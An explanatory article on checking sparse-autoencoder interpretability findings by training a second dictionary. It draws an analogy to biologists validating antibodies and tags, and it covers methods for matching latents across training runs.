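# Cross-checking interpretability findings with a second sparse autoencoder, as biologists use a second antibody

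## What a sparse autoencoder is and why one dictionary may not be enough

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The SAE rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers then try to attach a meaning to each direction, such as text in Arabic script or the vocabulary of court cases. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts compute its outputs. But training a second SAE on the same network yields a partly different dictionary. To check how much a result depends on the training run, researchers can look for the same result in another SAE, much as biologists check a protein label with a second antibody.

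### Activations and neurons

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called its activation vector. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the simplest way to interpret the vector is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts on which it responds strongly, and look for what they have in common. Often the texts have no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

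Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. A network can hold more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons if each feature gets its own direction, a fixed pattern of values across many neurons. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so they interfere with one another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this interference mathematically. Reading a feature's strength along its own direction returns the true strength plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between the two directions. The interference stays tolerable as long as only a few features are active at any one token. If this account is right, researchers need to recover the directions rather than analyze individual neurons.

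### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Each unit of an SAE is called a latent. It has a row of encoder weights, which determines when and how strongly it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the output when it fires. A feature is what researchers take a latent to represent, and they can be wrong. The number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

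For an activation vector $x$, the original ReLU design computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned centre $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, compares the rest with each encoder row, shifts each score by a learned bias $b_{\text{enc}}$, and turns negative scores into zero. The second line is the decoder: every latent $j$ that still has a positive activation $z_j$ contributes that amount of its direction $d_j$, and the sum is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

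$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the latent activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Without a penalty like this, the SAE could use thousands of latents at every token, and many different dictionaries would reconstruct equally well. Designers usually also fix each decoder direction at length one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that training could otherwise shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

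A TopK SAE drops the penalty and trains on the reconstruction loss alone. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues found that this design reconstructs better than the ReLU design for the same number of active latents. They also found that it avoids the penalty's side effect of pulling every activation towards zero, even when the feature is clearly present.

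In a toy example of both designs, the activation is $x = (2, 3)$ and each SAE has three latents, with $b_{\text{pre}}$ at zero and each encoder row equal to its decoder direction. The TopK SAE has $k = 1$. The ReLU SAE has $\lambda = 1$ and encoder biases of −2.5, −3.5 and −0.5.

| | Decoder direction | Score before bias | TopK activation | ReLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
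| Latent 2 | (0, 1) | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Reconstruction | | | (2.16, 2.88) | (1.86, 2.48) |
| Squared error | | | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The score of latent 3 is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, and 3.6 times its direction is very close to $x$. The ReLU version gives 3.1 instead because, with the penalty included, the total loss at 3.1 is 0.29 + 3.1 = 3.39, which is lower than the 0.04 + 3.6 = 3.64 for the more accurate answer.

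Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so for vectors of length one it is just the dot product. It ranges from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Latents 1 and 2 have a cosine similarity of 0, latents 1 and 3 of 0.6, and latents 2 and 3 of 0.8.

To judge a whole SAE, researchers commonly report explained variance, which compares its errors with those of a dummy that always answers with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

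$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Both sums run over a test set of activations. A value of 0.8 means that the reconstructions miss a fifth of the variation. A high value is weaker evidence of a good SAE than it seems. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering directions densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would be worthless. They also put the reconstructions of their largest SAE back into GPT-4. By one common measure, whose baseline is setting the activations to zero, the SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance at predicting text. Yet GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

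### From a latent to a claim

Latents don't come with labels. Bricken and colleagues focused on one dictionary of 4,096 latents, from a run they labelled A/1, and their analysis of its latent 3450 is a good example of how researchers arrive at a claim about a latent.

Researchers usually start by reading the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, which in this case were in Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Someone who reads only the top examples will therefore describe the latent as more specific to Arabic script than it is.

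Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model to do the reading. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which an explainer model is given 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description of the latent. A second model is then tested on how well it can use that description. In "detection", it has to identify which whole passages activate the latent. In "fuzzing", it has to identify the passages in which the right tokens are marked. Simulation, an older test that takes more compute, has the model predict the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values.

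These scores vary a good deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports simulation-type scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five latents of one early dictionary. The highest score, 0.57, went to a description that begins with the number 5 and goes on to personal names. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests with human ratings of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so a score is only a fair guide to what a person would think. Explanations can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" scored highly. They expect this problem to grow as wider SAEs produce more specific latents.

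Knowing when a latent fires doesn't show whether the network uses it, so researchers test this by intervening. In ablation, they remove one latent's contribution from the activation, which amounts to setting $z_j$ to zero, and then run the rest of the network. In steering, they add a multiple of the latent's decoder direction, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_j$, or hold the latent at a high value. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens. They also fixed latents at high values, and the model wrote text that fitted their interpretations. Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes, which reduced the prediction of the letter "s" more than any other.

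Intervening on a latent sometimes reveals an effect that isn't apparent from the examples that activate it. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with no simple pattern in its input that made the model write words related to reputation. Zhao treats ablation as evidence that a latent is necessary for a behaviour and steering as evidence that it is sufficient, but warns that either can push the network into states it would never reach on its own.

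### What the training run contributes

Bricken and colleagues considered whether their features described the training text rather than the model. They trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled and found little they could interpret except latents for single tokens. They also argued that because an SAE trains only on activations and receives no information about how later parts of the network use them, the sensible effects of their interventions on the output must come from the model. This is a strong argument against the text as the source. It does not rule out that the features depend on the SAE's training run, because a direction can have real and sensible effects on the output and still be one of several that training could have produced.

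In the toy case, suppose one run learns only the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another learns only (1, 0) and (0, 1). Given $x = (2, 3)$, the first SAE can describe it with one latent at 3.6 and the second with two latents at 2 and 3. Ablating the first run's only latent leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which is close to zero, while ablating the second run's (0, 1) latent leaves (2, 0). Both interventions may well change the network's output in a way that fits the label, yet one researcher would report one feature at this token and the other would report two. More data often resolves the disagreement, since sparsity favours directions that occur separately. But Zhao notes that if two features always occur together in the training data, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

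The training run can affect every step from latent to claim. It determines the latents' directions, and so what an ablation removes. It also determines how latents divide a subject between them, and so which examples the explainer model is given. In five of the examples that Bricken and colleagues sampled, the Arabic latent did not fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but a different Arabic latent did. The procedure does not show that another run would divide Arabic text in the same way.

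Researchers training an SAE choose its width, its training text, its sparsity level, and a remedy for latents that stop firing altogether. Without a remedy, up to 90% of latents stopped firing in experiments by Gao and colleagues. Paulo and colleagues saw signs of the effects of width and training text when they ran two SAEs, both trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, over 10 million tokens of text. About 30% of latents fired fewer than 200 times in the SAE with 131,000 latents, compared with about 10% in the SAE with 16,000, which suggested to them that the wider one had learned more features specific to its training data. Training also starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. No one chooses a seed for a scientific reason, so a conclusion that changes with the seed is hard to defend as a fact about the network.

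Researchers paid less attention to this worry in the early years because they had a larger ambition, which was to list every feature in a model. Only a complete list would let them rule out the involvement of some dangerous kind of feature in a given computation. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's October 2023 announcement of the work on A/1, reported more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons and described the next main obstacle to interpreting large models as "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues were more guarded in the technical paper, where they declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned towards the former because they had found close counterparts of several latents, including the Arabic one, in a dictionary trained on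 a second model. That comparison changed both the model and the SAE, so it could not isolate the effect of the SAE's own training run.

Expectations for SAEs have since fallen. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among their known failure modes, and Zhao calls an SAE a "feature proposal" that still needs testing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, say that the usefulness of SAEs depends on whether their features are reproducible across training runs. A finding from one SAE may therefore describe the network or only that SAE's training run. Further examples, better explanations and more ablations can't settle which, because they all draw on the same dictionary. A second SAE, trained on the same activations from a different seed, can test whether the finding recurs.

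## How biologists cross-check a label with a second one

Most proteins are invisible under a light microscope, so biologists attach a visible label to the protein they are studying and record where the signal appears. A label does for a protein roughly what a latent does for a feature. In both cases, researchers observe a stand-in because they cannot observe the thing itself, and a fault in the stand-in can pass into the results unnoticed. Comparing two labels is one of several standard checks biologists use for such faults, and it catches some faults much better than others.

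### Antibodies, tags and their faults

An antibody is an immune-system protein that binds to a small patch, called an epitope, on another molecule. Biologists choose an antibody that should bind the protein they are studying, attach a dye or a colour-producing enzyme to the antibody, and apply it to cells or slices of tissue. The Human Protein Atlas' *Proposed guidelines for antibody validation* (2016) put the number of commercial antibodies for human proteins at over two million.

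An antibody gives a misleading result when it binds a protein other than its target, a fault known as off-target binding, because the stain looks the same whichever protein it binds. The result also depends on how researchers prepare the sample. According to *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies*, boiling tissue or soaking it in acid or alkali changes the shape of its proteins, so an antibody that works after one preparation may fail after another.

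A fluorescent tag largely avoids the problem of binding the wrong target. Researchers join the gene for a glowing protein, such as green fluorescent protein (GFP), to the gene for the protein they are studying, and the cell makes the two as a single molecule. The light therefore comes from the intended protein, but the tag is bulky and can change how that protein folds, what it binds to and where it goes. *Reassessment of the roles of coronin proteins as actin effectors* reports that coronin 1 overlapped significantly more with the cell's actin filaments when it carried a green tag. The researchers had stained both the tagged and the untagged protein with antibodies, so the difference did not come from the method of detection.

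Antibodies and tags tend to fail in different ways, so agreement between them is good evidence that a protein's observed location is right. In *Immunofluorescence and fluorescent-protein tagging show high correlation for protein localization* (2013), Stadler and colleagues compared the two methods on more than 500 human proteins, using antibodies in fixed cells and tags in living ones. For 80% of the proteins, both methods showed the same distribution within the cell. This agreement also let them assign locations to 250 proteins that had none before. Some disagreements were systematic, and some depended on which end of the protein carried the tag.

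Checking whether two labels place a protein in the same compartment is a fairly coarse test, though. *Fluorescence Intensity of Protein Tags Is Dependent on Their Subcellular Location* reports a finer comparison, in which cells made two versions of one enzyme, one with a green tag and one with a red tag. The researchers expected the two signals to overlap almost completely, but the average correlation across 36 cells was 0.81. Two labels can therefore give somewhat different signals even when they are known to mark the same protein.

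### Five ways to test an antibody

In 2016 the International Working Group for Antibody Validation, an ad hoc group of scientists, proposed five strategies for testing whether an antibody binds its intended target. Uhlen, Bandrowski and colleagues (2016) presented the group's strategies in *A proposal for validation of antibodies* and asked researchers to apply them separately to each use of an antibody, because different techniques treat samples so differently. According to *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research*, the group encouraged researchers to use as many of the strategies as feasible.

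Edfors, Hober and colleagues (2018) adapted all five to the Western blot in *Enhanced validation of antibodies for research applications*. In a Western blot, researchers separate a sample's proteins by size in a gel and then apply the antibody, which should produce a band where the target is. The table's last column gives the number of antibodies that passed each of their tests.

| Strategy | What researchers do | What a pass counts against | Passed |
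|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Delete or silence the target's gene and check that the signal falls | Most of the signal coming from other proteins | 217 |
| Orthogonal | Measure the target across several samples without an antibody and compare the levels with the antibody's signal | The signal following some other protein | 711 |
| Independent antibodies | Compare the antibody with another that binds a different part of the same protein | Off-target binding peculiar to one antibody | 1,922 |
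| Recombinant expression | Make cells produce the target in quantity and check that the signal rises | The antibody being unable to bind the target | 2,190 |
| Immunocapture mass spectrometry | Pull out whatever the antibody binds and identify it | The antibody mainly binding another protein | 2,888 |

Altogether, 6,014 antibodies passed at least one test and 1,630 passed at least two. These are mostly counts of successes, so they cannot be read as pass rates. The tests also differ in strength, and the largest number in the table is for the test that Edfors and colleagues consider weakest. In that test, they cut the gel into slices and used mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins from their fragments, to find which slices held the target. They did not pull out what the antibody had bound, so a pass means only that the antibody's band and the target were at about the same position in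 the gel, where there may also be many other proteins of similar size.

Two antibodies against an enzyme called HNMT each gave a band at a similar position, but a matching size can be weak evidence that both antibodies detect the same protein. Edfors and colleagues measured the amount of the enzyme in a panel of cell lines by mass spectrometry. The first antibody's signal rose and fell with those amounts but the second's did not, so only the first passed. Of the 53 antibodies they tested this way, 46 reached the required correlation of 0.5.

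They also tried a cheaper measurement, the amount of RNA that cells had copied from the target's gene, and 39 of the 53 passed. Eight of the 14 that failed had passed with mass spectrometry. In those eight cases, RNA levels varied less than fivefold across the cell lines, which was too little for a correlation to show. An antibody can therefore fail the RNA check without being faulty.

That caution applies to the independent-antibody check too. Some antibodies had inconclusive results, and in every such case Edfors and colleagues attributed these results to non-specific staining by the other antibody in the pair. The check also requires researchers to know where each antibody binds, and for most antibodies on the market they don't. A pass applies only to the kind of sample tested, because an antibody that is specific in one kind of sample may bind many other proteins in another. Edfors and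 colleagues therefore advise against calling an antibody "good" or "bad".

### Thirteen antibodies against one receptor

Many breast cancers grow in response to oestrogen, which acts through a receptor called ERα, and doctors treat them with drugs that target this receptor. When researchers discovered a second oestrogen receptor, ERβ, in 1996, they hoped it would be another drug target. Over the next two decades, many studies reported ERβ in breast tissue, but their results conflicted on how it related to the course of the disease, and no treatment followed. Andersson, Sundberg and colleagues tested whether the antibodies used to detect ERβ were the cause of these problems in *Insufficient antibody validation challenges oestrogen receptor beta research* (2017).

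The first test used 13 antibodies and four cell lines. Two of the lines made no detectable ERβ RNA, and the other two were the same lines engineered to produce the protein. Eleven antibodies stained the cells that lacked ERβ, including PPG5/10, one of the two that researchers used most. The only two that passed were 14C8, the other popular antibody, and PPZ0506, which was rarely used.

The two remaining antibodies gave different results on tissue. 14C8 stained cell nuclei in breast and colorectal cancer and PPZ0506 did not, so at least one of them was misleading. To find out which, Andersson and colleagues pulled out the proteins that each antibody had bound and identified them by mass spectrometry. PPZ0506 had bound mainly ERβ, while 14C8 had bound mainly POU2F1, an unrelated protein that turned up whether or not the cells made ERβ. One form of POU2F1 weighs almost exactly the same as ERβ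 (58.7 against 59 kilodaltons), so a Western blot could hardly separate them. The engineered cells contained four times as much ERβ RNA as POU2F1 RNA, which suggests that 14C8 binds POU2F1 more readily than ERβ even when ERβ is plentiful.

RNA data supported the same conclusion. Andersson and colleagues examined 995 breast tumours and 99 samples of normal breast, and found none with enough ERβ RNA to expect detectable protein. Across 44 normal tissues, PPZ0506 staining matched the RNA measurements except in a few weakly stained cells in placenta. The antibody detected ERβ in testis, ovary and lymphoid cells, among others, but not in breast.

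Most of the studies that had reported ERβ in breast used the antibodies 14C8 or PPG5/10. (In a *Corrigendum* (2017), Andersson and colleagues reassigned two earlier papers from 14C8 to PPG5/10, including one they had cited as evidence that 14C8 works well.) Both antibodies stain nuclei in breast cancer, so a laboratory that used one to confirm the other could easily have concluded that the receptor was there. But the two were binding different proteins, and PPG5/10 bound a range of nuclear proteins with no sign of ERβ among them. ERβ is found in the nucleus, but so are many other proteins, so agreement on nuclear staining in breast cancer was weak evidence that both antibodies had bound ERβ. The two would have been less likely to agree by chance in a cell-by-cell comparison across many tissues.

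Researchers now have better pairs of antibodies to choose from. *Insights into the Role of Estrogen Receptor β in Triple-Negative Breast Cancer*, a later review, names PPZ0506, MC10 and PA1-313 as the best performers. MC10 binds near the same end of the protein as PPZ0506, while PA1-313 binds a different region and so provides a more independent check. However, PA1-313 binds only one form of ERβ, whereas PPZ0506 binds all five. In a tissue that contains only one of the other four forms, the two should give different results even when both work correctly.

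### Several tags, one false cluster

The Clp proteases are enzymes that break down other proteins in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Many researchers had tagged them with fluorescent proteins, seen bright clusters and concluded that the clusters had a biological role. But Landgraf, Okumus and colleagues (2012) found in *Segregation of molecules at cell division reveals native protein localization* that the enzymes are spread evenly through the cell.

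They checked without relying on seeing the clusters, by using how a dividing cell shares out its contents. A cluster has to go to one daughter cell or the other, while evenly spread molecules divide roughly in half. Comparing newly separated daughters therefore shows how the molecules were arranged before division.

Many commonly used fluorescent proteins produced the false clusters when attached to proteins that assemble into complexes of several identical copies, such as the Clp protease ClpP. Every copy in such a complex carries a tag, so tags that stick to one another even weakly can link many complexes into a visible clump. ClpP is so prone to this that Ke, Landgraf and colleagues (2016) used it in *Visualization of Periplasmic and Cytoplasmic Proteins with a Self-Labeling Protein Tag* to test whether a new tag sticks to itself.

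Swapping one common fluorescent protein for another would probably have produced the same clusters. A swap helps when the new tag lacks the suspected fault. Landgraf and colleagues retagged five other proteins that reportedly formed clusters, using the fluorescent protein least prone to pairing up. The results suggested that the tags had caused those clusters as well. *Protein aggregates encode epigenetic memory of stressful encounters in individual Escherichia coli* describes a similar experiment on the protein IbpA, using bacterial strains nearly identical except for the tag. A smaller share of cells had bright spots when the tags were ones that do not pair up, and the researchers concluded that the label had caused the pattern in earlier reports.

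Tags can also share a bias because they share an ancestor. In *Fluorescent protein and peptide tags alter condensate formation and dynamics in vivo*, Dörner, Gut and colleagues (2025) attached 16 tags separately to DDX3X, a human protein that gathers into granules when a cell is under stress. They compared the results with antibody staining of the untagged protein. Three green and yellow tags made the granules larger and more numerous. Two red tags, mCherry and mScarlet-I, reduced the number of granules but left their size about the same. Dörner and colleagues attribute this difference to the tags' evolutionary origins, since many of the green ones descend from the same jellyfish protein. Comparing a green tag with a red one would have exposed the problem, but two tags from the jellyfish family could both have shown the same oversized granules.

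The same study also gives reason not to distrust all tags. The tags Dörner and colleagues tried had no such effect on two other granule proteins, G3BP1 and SRRM2. When they engineered cells to make tagged DDX3X at its natural level, most of the distortions became much milder, although mCherry still reduced the granules drastically.

### What "orthogonal" means

In antibody validation, an orthogonal check is one that uses no antibody, such as mass spectrometry or an RNA measurement. *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples* reports that many antibody vendors use the term more loosely, for comparing one antibody's signal in cells that make the target and cells that do not. Of the 107 researchers surveyed, 72.0% reported using at least one of the working group's five strategies under the loose definition, but only 58.9% did under the strict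 one. Only 36 had heard of the five-strategy framework.

A second SAE can look like an orthogonal check on the first, because it is a separate network that learned a separate dictionary. By the strict definition it is not one. Comparing two SAEs corresponds to the independent-antibody check, and the orthogonal check corresponds to a method that uses no SAE, such as a classifier trained directly on the activations. (In geometry "orthogonal" means perpendicular, which is yet another matter, and an awkward one in a subject full of directions.)

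The distinction matters because tools of the same kind can share faults. Two antibodies applied to slices of the same tissue go through the same preparation, and two SAEs trained with the same method can share an error it causes. In the ERβ case, two widely used antibodies both indicated that the receptor was present in breast cancer, but the RNA data contradicted them. Orthogonal checks also have weaknesses. *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies* notes that RNA levels do not always follow protein levels closely, and that most vendors and publications never calculate whether the correlation they present is statistically significant.

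### From proteins to dictionaries

The next table compares the two fields by analogy. The antibody studies provide no evidence about SAEs, so each row needs its own justification. The examples use the Arabic-script latent from dictionary A/1.

| In biology | In a dictionary | With the Arabic latent |
|---|---|---|
| Target protein | The feature that the network is supposed to represent | Arabic script |
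| Label | A latent | Latent 3450 of A/1 |
| Epitope | The pattern in the activation vector that the latent's encoder row responds to | A direction in the 512-neuron layer |
| Off-target binding | Firing where the feature is absent | The 19% of its active tokens that were not in Arabic script |
| Knockout control | Inputs that lack the feature but are otherwise similar, on which the latent should not fire | The same passages in Latin letters |
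| Second label | A matching latent in a separately trained dictionary | An Arabic latent from a run with another seed |
| Orthogonal method | A test of the same claim without an SAE | A classifier trained on activations from Arabic and other text |

A knockout control removes the protein and leaves the antibody alone, to see whether the stain disappears. Ablation is easy to mistake for its counterpart in the knockout row because it also involves removing something and observing the consequences, but it removes the label's own contribution. That makes it closer to the other common use of knockouts, in which biologists delete a gene to learn what its protein does. Ablation can show that a latent's direction matters to the network while leaving open whether the researcher has described the latent correctly.

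A tag's typical fault is that it changes the thing it marks. SAE experiments have a similar problem only when researchers change the network's state by ablating a latent, steering with it or replacing an activation with its reconstruction. What they observe may then be partly an effect of that change. Using an SAE only to read activations doesn't affect the network.

The analogy is weakest at the first row. A biologist who orders an antibody usually knows already that the protein exists. Researchers can use the gene's sequence to predict the protein's approximate size and to decide what to delete for a knockout, and different laboratories can use it as a common definition of the target. Edfors and colleagues point out that the five strategies need no prior knowledge of the protein beyond that sequence. A feature has no sequence, and a researcher usually proposes it only after the dictionary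 exists, by reading what one of the latents responds to. Arabic script is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can tell from the characters whether it is present and count the latent's errors. For a latent described as "irony" or "an intention to deceive", researchers may have no independent way to tell which inputs contain the feature, and so no clean way to set up the control that eliminated 11 of the 13 ERβ antibodies.

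The independent-antibody check requires two antibodies that bind different parts of the protein, called epitopes, so that both are unlikely to bind the same stray protein. Researchers who look for the same latent in two dictionaries, however, usually look for nearly the same direction, which is more like using two antibodies for one epitope. Such a match is good evidence that the direction is not an accident of one training run, but much weaker evidence about what the direction means. If some unrelated kind of text also pushes activations that way, both latents will tend to fire on it. A latent from another layer that fires on the same inputs might be a closer equivalent of an antibody for a different epitope.

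Disagreement is also harder to interpret with dictionaries than with antibodies. When two antibodies give conflicting results for one protein, biologists can normally suspect that at least one is faulty. They can look up exceptions such as PPZ0506 and PA1-313, which differ in the forms of the protein they bind. Two dictionaries may disagree quite often without either being faulty, because one can use a single latent for what the other divides among several. A latent may also lack a counterpart because the second dictionary has a gap, much as a sound antibody can fail the comparison because the other antibody stains everything.

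Finally, biologists know before they stain a cell that two antibodies against ERβ are meant to bind the same target, but researchers comparing latents have to search the second dictionary for the one that best resembles the latent they started with. There are often tens of thousands of candidates, so the best match may look fairly similar by chance. Before counting a match as agreement, researchers therefore need a rule for pairing latents and an estimate of how similar the best pair would look by chance.

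## How the latents of two dictionaries are matched

Researchers usually pair latents by comparing their decoder directions, and sometimes by comparing the inputs on which the latents fire. They use several matching rules, and the same two dictionaries can seem to agree closely under one rule and hardly at all under another.

### Why latents have no fixed order

There is no reason to expect latent 3450 of one training run to resemble latent 3450 of another, because a latent's position in its dictionary is arbitrary. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of directions, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. Paulo and Belrose (2026) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with a "shuffled" SAE, made by reordering the encoder rows of a trained SAE and reordering the decoder directions to match. The shuffled SAE computes exactly the same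 function and has the same features as the original, though its weights may look very different.

In a ReLU SAE, the lengths of the decoder directions are arbitrary too. Doubling a latent's encoder row and bias doubles its activation, and halving its decoder direction cancels the change. Fixing each decoder direction's length at one, as is usual, removes this freedom, and cosine similarity ignores length anyway. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, uses these facts to test the matching procedure by reordering and rescaling the latents in a copy of an SAE and requiring the matching to recover the original order.

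### One-to-one matching

Suppose dictionaries A and B have $n$ latents each. One-to-one matching starts with the cosine similarity of every latent in A with every latent in B:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{d^A_i \cdot d^B_j}{\lVert d^A_i \rVert \, \lVert d^B_j \rVert}$$

It then gives each latent $i$ in A its own partner $\pi(i)$ in B, choosing the pairing with the largest total similarity. The average over that best pairing is the mean matched cosine:

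$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,\pi(i)} \qquad\qquad \text{mean matched cosine} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{i,\pi^*(i)}$$

Here is a small example with three latents in each dictionary.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

These latents can be paired in only six ways, but the number of pairings grows as $n!$, so nobody can try them all for a real dictionary. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. It assigns a number to each row and column so that no cosine exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. It then adjusts the numbers until it can build a complete pairing from cosines that equal those sums.

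In the example, the numbers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40 for the rows and 0.15, 0 and 0 for the columns meet the condition. Every complete pairing uses each row and each column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.10. Pairing A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3 gives 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.40 = 2.10, so no other pairing has a higher total. The mean matched cosine is 0.70.

The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of $n$. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report that comparing two dictionaries of 65,536 latents took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

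Their score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is the mean matched cosine with each cosine replaced by its absolute value, so a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. This can overstate the agreement between most SAEs, because their latent activations are never negative, so latents with directions $d$ and $-d$ always push the reconstruction in opposite ways. The name can also mislead, because *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC for the correlation between matched latents' activations and calls the score for directions "decoder cosine similarity".

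### Nearest-neighbour matching

A simpler rule gives each latent in A whichever latent in B is most similar to it, even if another latent in A already has that partner. The average of these best similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), a formula that *Sparse Transformer* (2026) credits to work by Sharkey and others from 2022:

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j C_{ij}$$

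In the example, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.75. B1 is now the partner of both A1 and A2, and B2 has no partner. The result also depends on which dictionary the matching starts from. If it starts from B, the best similarities are 0.95, 0.75 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.70. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) deals with this by combining the two directions into one symmetric score.

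Gerasimov and colleagues prefer nearest neighbours because the search takes much less compute and treats each latent separately. When they switched to Hungarian matching as a check, 97.8% of the latents with a match under either method had one under both. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity under both rules. The exceptions were latents like A2, whose nearest neighbour was matched to another latent.

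The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching matters more for an individual latent when one dictionary uses a single latent for what the other splits into two. Suppose A contains the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and B has a single latent halfway between them in place of both. Its cosine with each is 0.71. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both of A's latents with it, while one-to-one matching pairs only one of them with it and matches the other to a different latent in B.

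*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) excludes such cases with an "exclusive" matching rule, which links every pair of latents whose cosine is at least 0.7 and keeps a link only if neither latent has any other. In the three-latent example this rule keeps no links, because A2 is linked to both B1 and B2, and B1 is linked to both A1 and A2. In real dictionaries the rule made little difference. For SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of latents matched under an ordinary one-to-one rule and 25–57% under the exclusive one.

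### Where to set the threshold

Under both rules, every latent gets a partner, even A3, whose best match has a similarity of only 0.40. To count recurring features, researchers therefore need a minimum similarity, and most use 0.7. Paulo and Belrose chose that value, Peng and colleagues adopted it from them, and Gerasimov and colleagues took it from other earlier work.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a match can be fairly loose. The main argument for a cutoff near 0.7 is that similarities tend to fall into two groups. Paulo and Belrose found one group of close counterparts and another of nearly unrelated pairs, with fewer in between. In one of their examples, with a cosine of 0.75, the explanations of both latents were about percent symbols. In another, with a cosine of 0.44, one explanation was about abbreviated references in legal citations and the other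 was about punctuation marks. They chose low-similarity examples in which one latent had a good explanation and the other had a poor one, so those pairs make the contrast look sharper than it is.

Song and colleagues checked more systematically whether matched latents with a higher cosine are closer in meaning. They sorted the pairs by cosine and had language models write an explanation for each latent and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. The average rating rose from 1.7 for cosines of about 0.1 to 4.1 for cosines between 0.34 and 0.58, and to 8.3 for cosines between 0.58 and 1. Because the top group is so wide, the result cannot show that 0.7 is a better cutoff than 0.6 or 0.8.

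Paulo and Belrose also apply a stricter rule that uses each latent's encoder row as well as its decoder direction. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. This guards against matching latents that add similar directions to the reconstruction but respond to different patterns in the activations.

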